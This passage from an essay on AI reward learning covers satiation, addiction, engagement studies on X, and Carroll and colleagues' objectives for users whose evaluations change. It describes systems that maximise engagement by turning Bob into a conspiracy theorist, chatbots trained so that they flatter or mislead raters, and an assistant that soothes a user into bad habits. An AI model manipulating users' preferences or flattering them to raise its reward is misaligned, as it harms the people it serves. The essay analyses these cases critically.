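Recommender systems face the same problem when people tire of what they have just heard or watched. One way to model satiation is to give each item a fixed appeal and subtract a penalty that grows with each exposure and then fades. Suppose a song is worth 3 to a listener when fresh. Each play adds 2 to the penalty in the next slot, and that amount halves with every slot after that. Four plays in a row are worth 3, 1, 0 and −0.5. If the service plays the song in every other slot, the value of each play settles at about 1.67.

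A learner without the penalty would rate the song at about 0.9 from the four consecutive plays and might stop playing it. If the learner had seen only first plays, it would rate the song at 3 and might play it over and over. Both mistakes come from treating the song's appeal at one moment as its appeal in general.

The model also suggests that waiting can distinguish satiation from a change in taste. If the song is worth 3 again after a month without it, the listener was only temporarily tired of it. If it is still worth 1, the listener's taste has probably changed. This matches Loewenstein's point that visceral factors, unlike changes in taste, leave no lasting change in behaviour.

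Asking listeners how soon they will tire of a song may give the wrong penalty for repeating it. Read and van Leeuwen cite experiments by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same music or food. Another study found that people choosing snacks in advance asked for more variety than they wanted when the time came. These findings seem to conflict with projection bias, which predicts that people underestimate changes in their tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues wrote that virtually all the evidence they knew of fitted projection bias, and named annoyance at noise as a possible exception. Satiation looks like another exception.

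### Putting hunger into the state

If one rule can cover every level of hunger, a developer could add hunger to the description of the situation and keep a single reward function. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the function would then depend on the person's cognitive state before and after each step:

$$R(s,\theta,a,s',\theta')$$

They reply that this doesn't settle whose evaluation the number should express. A person is hungry before breakfast and full afterward, and may judge being served it differently in each state. Scoring each step by the person's state when it begins is the obvious choice, but it ignores θ′ and is only one of several possible objectives. The formula includes the person's state but doesn't specify how to use it, so the developer has to choose an objective.

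Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary decision problem with a single, unchanging reward function can always represent a developer's choice of how to score a whole course of events. The proof adds the entire history to the state and gives all the reward at the end, but it assumes the developer has already made that difficult choice.

Their objection is right in general, but it matters much less for satiation than for some other changes, because hungry and full people can agree about what food is worth in each state. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another one but can agree that breakfast will be welcome tomorrow. In the homeostatic example, the full person and the hungry person both accept that food is worth 11 at level 4 and −1 at level 10. Adding hunger to the state therefore removes the apparent conflict, so there is no need to choose between two evaluations.

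The example of Diana and her AI personal trainer is different because her tired and energised evaluations conflict over the same case, a nudge while she is tired. When energised, she favours that nudge, even though she knows she won't want it at the time. A reward function that includes her tiredness still needs a number for that case, and the formula doesn't determine whether it should be −100 or 100.

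The empathy gap makes this test harder to apply, because people can also disagree with their future selves by mistake. Someone who has just had a large dinner may say they won't want breakfast. They have mispredicted their hunger, and a developer can correct the mistake by watching what they do in the morning. Someone else may say, "I'll want a cigarette tonight, but don't give me one." This person correctly predicts the craving and doesn't want it satisfied. Read and van Leeuwen make the same point about Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew his preferences would change when he heard the Sirens. An observer who knew only that a person's later choice differed from what they said earlier couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake or given in to a craving they had foreseen.

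### Wants that people disown

Drug addiction can be hard for a reward learner to distinguish from hunger. In both cases the desire grows with time since the last dose or meal, satisfying it brings relief, and the same homeostatic rule could describe the person's choices. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, whereas hardly anyone regrets wanting dinner when hungry.

Eating returns a hungry person to a set point that stays where it was, but taking a drug can raise the set point. Suppose a dose moves a user from level 9 to level 10 but also raises the set point from 10 to 11. The user is still one unit short. When the drug wears off and the level falls back to 9, the user is two units short, and the drive has risen from 1 to 4. A reward function that includes the relief but not the rise in the set point will favor another dose every time.

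Loewenstein distinguishes the actual value of a good, which is the value a person's behaviour implies, from its desired value, which is the value the person thinks is in their own interest. He proposes that the gap between the two grows as a visceral factor such as hunger or craving becomes stronger. A slightly sleepy person who leaves work early may have no gap, while a cocaine addict mid-binge may have an enormous one. Loewenstein quotes a report that for people in this condition food, sleep, money and loved ones "lose all significance".

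On this account, hunger and addiction differ in degree. A dieter may disown the wish for a doughnut, and some people who drink or smoke have no wish to stop. A developer therefore can't decide whether to count a craving as a preference just by knowing what kind of craving it is. The person's own attitude to the craving is better evidence, but it can also depend on their state when asked. Abstinent addicts often believe that they can use a little without relapsing, because they underestimate the craving that even a small amount will bring. One writer on alcoholism thinks that keeping the memory of craving fresh is a major part of preventing relapse. Alcoholics Anonymous does this by bringing people who have stopped drinking together with newcomers who describe their present misery.

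A sober person could therefore reject drinking partly because they fail to imagine the craving, just as a drinker could choose to drink partly because they can think of nothing else. A person's rejection of a want is more convincing when they are feeling that want. Loewenstein describes Charlie T, a former heroin user who, after a long time without the drug, rushed out of his house to find it, knowing as he did so that it was disastrous for him. An empathy gap cannot explain that judgement, because Charlie was craving heroin when he made it.

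People can even act without any want that they recognise. Loewenstein describes a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. Shortly before lunch, she told an examiner that she wasn't hungry and wouldn't like a steak. A few minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. The examiner called her back, pointed out what she had just done and asked again, and she gave the same answers. A reward function learned from her behaviour at the table would assign a very large reward to food. It would predict her next meal well, but it would be hard to call that reward her preference.

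## What depends on calling the learned reward a preference

The reward learned from the woman who pushed other patients aside leads to the same predictions whether or not anyone calls it her preference, so the dispute can seem to be only about a word. In Gul and Pesendorfer's sense of "prefer", she did prefer the food.

Once a developer calls a learned reward a preference, serving it looks like a way to benefit people, or at least to respect them. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out a view of well-being on which, in its simplest form, getting what you want is good for you in itself. Most philosophers who hold this view also think that satisfying a stronger desire does you more good. *The Econ within or the Econ above* describes preference satisfaction as still the dominant standard of welfare in economics.

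Consider the five people who each take the doughnut three times in four. One could argue that a machine benefits them by bringing them doughnuts, since they prefer doughnuts and people benefit from getting what they prefer, but this seems sound only because "prefer" changes its meaning. All five prefer the doughnut if the word only describes a pattern of choice, but people don't always benefit from getting what they prefer in that sense. If the word means wanting something in a way that makes it good to get, their choices don't show that all five prefer the doughnut. The one who wrongly thinks the salad is stale, for example, would gladly swap if they knew it was fresh.

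### Six things an AI system could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that developers might want an AI system to follow.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend something harmful or misinformed |
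| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People make choices that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Somebody has to correct the preferences people actually show |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

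The word "preference" appears in two of these rows, but researchers often use it for the others too. A rater might pick one answer because it followed the prompt more closely, another because it gave safer medical advice and a third because it was fairer to someone the user was complaining about. These judgements concern instructions, interests and values, but the dataset records all of them as preferences.

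Gabriel raises three problems with following revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction, extreme impatience or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of which are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

Modelling biases and false beliefs could help with some preferences that harm the person who holds them, but not with malicious ones. Gabriel, following Hume, holds that someone can be fully informed, reason well about how to reach their goals, and still want to hurt people. So even if a method recovered informed preferences perfectly, it wouldn't follow that a machine ought to satisfy them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences aren't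 enough for aligning AI systems, although developers still rely heavily on them.

### Longer visits and unhappier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could go wrong by trusting revealed preferences. They start with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest might have welcomed more.

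Their model applies this to a stream of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. There is also a probability *q*, after each item, that the considered self is still interested. While the interest lasts, an item is worth *v* on average to the considered self, and afterwards it is worth nothing. The time each item takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. The expected benefit of a visit to the considered self, *S*, and the expected number of items, *T*, are

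$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The considered self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if *S* would be negative. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
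| Slightly stronger pull | 0.85 | 0.75 | None: the user stays away | 0 |
| No pull, but longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Strong pull and longer-lasting interest both double the length of a visit, but strong pull eliminates the visit's benefit while longer-lasting interest doubles it. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish these changes. If it keeps strengthening the pull because visits keep getting longer, the user eventually quits without warning. In another version of the model, though, more gripping items are also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

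The model uses no data, so it shows that engagement and welfare can diverge but not how often they do. Its conclusions about welfare also depend on which self's desires are called the user's "preferences". Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the user could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the considered self's as the "actual" ones. If they had chosen the impulsive self's instead, the model would predict the same behaviour, but making content more tempting to that self would count as an improvement.

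### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

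Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations) than the most recent tweets. But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. The selected tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the side they opposed (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one.

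Users were at least as happy with the algorithm's tweets overall, and the conflict between engagement and stated wants was modest and concerned politics. These results therefore don't support the idea that the two are generally opposed.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from leaving out tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So the users' stated wants may also have been biased in favour of their own political group. With a larger pool, they might have chosen some civil tweets from the other side.

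Different kinds of engagement can also suggest different preferences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 users of X about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed the users' own values (average correlation 0.30). But the algorithm tended to promote posts from those accounts that expressed values the users ranked lower (average correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

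Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts in order to argue with them. This is plausible but needs a direct test, because only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagements were replies. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may get more posts like it. "Revealed preference" is ambiguous even for one person on one website, because the person's likes and replies may reveal different rankings.

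People's own statements are not a reliable alternative. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help, but it had almost no relationship with their choices. The strongest influence was the effort involved, with a correlation of about 0.6. Users were clearly wrong about urgency, but the paper's term "inversion" is a little strong, because they gave effort an average rank of 2.18, just behind urgency's 2.06.

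Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the PRISM ratings given by 1,396 people with how much they had said beforehand that they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. People who put a high priority on a quality tended to favour chatbots that other people saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of that quality calculated from the text. Length, formatting and other features that the survey hadn't asked about were at least as closely related to the ratings as those measures. Specific requests were more informative than stated priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings.

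This evidence is a reason to be wary of general statements about what matters to people. It is weaker evidence against the Twitter study's question about particular tweets, because people can be wrong about why they dislike a tweet and still know that they don't want more like it.

### How to make Bob a conspiracy theorist

An AI system can also change what a person wants. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can expose him to some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which keeps or restores his original outlook. With that outlook, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100.

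| Who evaluates three steps | Exposing him every time | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob with his original outlook | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 300 | −300 |

Over two steps, the evaluations Bob makes at each step add up to 0 if he is exposed and 20 if he is left alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead to maximise this total will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects the user's state when clicking.

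If all of these evaluations are preferences, one could say that the system gave Bob more of what he preferred. But it did so by replacing his preferences with ones that were easier to satisfy, and at the start he would have objected to every step.

A defender of adding up the evaluations might reply that if Bob really minded, he would have scored the first exposure lower. A score of −171 would protect him over three steps, but over 100 steps he would need a score below −8,900, because 99 later steps would be worth 100 each. Carroll and colleagues add that if Bob could adjust his scores this way, his conspiracy-minded self could raise its scores in response, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

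Adding up the scores also assumes that Bob's rewards are on the same scale before and after he changes, which reward learning gives little reason to believe. A method that fixes β at 1 infers larger rewards from more consistent choices. If becoming a conspiracy theorist makes Bob choose twice as consistently, and his true reward for exposure is then only 50, the method would still return 100. With the true reward, three exposures add up to −100 + 50 + 50 = 0, and leaving him alone is better.

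### Eight ways to choose an evaluator

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when a person's evaluations change. The objectives differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. The table shows what the system would do to Bob under each objective if he starts with his original outlook and the system plans at least three steps ahead. It also includes Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

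| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Expose | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Expose | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
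| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system mustn't alter how they would have changed without it | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the developer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may judge the result worse than inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

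Using Bob's initial evaluation protects him, but the same rule pushes Derek into a life he will hate. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone regardless of what the developer thinks of them, but they often prevent a system from doing anything useful. Under ParetoUD, each additional state of mind that the developer considers can rule out more actions.

These small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Developers who keep their usual training methods are still choosing an objective. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary chatbot training to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have flattered or misled them.

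### Diana has the same numbers

Diana's scores for a nudge from her AI personal trainer when she is tired and when she is energised match Bob's scores for exposure before and after his conversion. Her scores for being left alone also match his. A nudge energises her, and without one she is tired again at the next step. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so each of the eight objectives gives the same result for both.

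Yet many people who would condemn the system for exposing Bob might approve of nudging Diana. They could say that the energised Diana is a better judge of what is good for her, while Bob's new outlook is a product of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also consider exposing Bob undesirable, but they find it hard to say whether nudging Diana is acceptable, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

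If the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, it needs a rule that uses more than the learned numbers and how they change. Those numbers represent how each version of a person evaluates an action, but not which version has the authority to decide.

One reply is that the description leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible but think collecting everything relevant would be very hard. The reply is still a good one, because some of the missing facts are easy to ask about. Diana may have installed the trainer so that it would nudge her when she was tired, while nobody asked Bob whether he wanted a new outlook. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in a person's outlook as well as events in the world. A developer who used such scores would still have to decide whether to trust the opinion Bob held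 of his conversion before it happened or the one he held afterward.

### Overruling people for their own good

Choosing which version of a person to trust can easily become paternalism. A developer who dismisses a choice as biased or as a mere craving may be replacing the user's judgement with their own. Gabriel points out that finding informed preferences means applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences people show, so the result no longer comes from observation alone. If the developer designs the correction, their opinions about a sensible life can also enter the learned reward.

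But a rule against overruling people doesn't always settle what to do. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing overrules what she wants now, but helping overrules an instruction she gave for this situation. In another version, the assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling genuinely content, though her earlier self might have been horrified by how the assistant made her content.

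Welfare economists face a similar choice. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that their approaches differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer what is good for people from their choices. One is consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to the person's own choices, and the other is that what is good for a person shouldn't depend on the context of the choice. These principles conflict in the case of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him on some days and fruit on others, but if the display shouldn't matter, at least one of those choices has to lose its authority.

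The risk of paternalism varies with the cause of the choice and with who makes the correction. If a person wrongly believes the salad isn't fresh, a machine can tell them it is and let them choose again, which overrules nobody. Helping someone resist a craving is easier to defend if they asked beforehand. It is much harder to defend correcting a bias the person doesn't recognise in favour of a preference they have never expressed. Infante and colleagues would add that this preference may not exist.

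The word "preference" can also protect people. A company that ignores its users' preferences seems to owe them an explanation, but it could more easily dismiss a complaint as a passing cognitive state. A user angry about a product change may have a good reason for wanting the old version back, yet the neutral term "cognitive state" leaves open whether even a justified complaint deserves weight. And if a developer adopts that term but keeps maximising the same learned reward, the chatbot will flatter its users as much as before.
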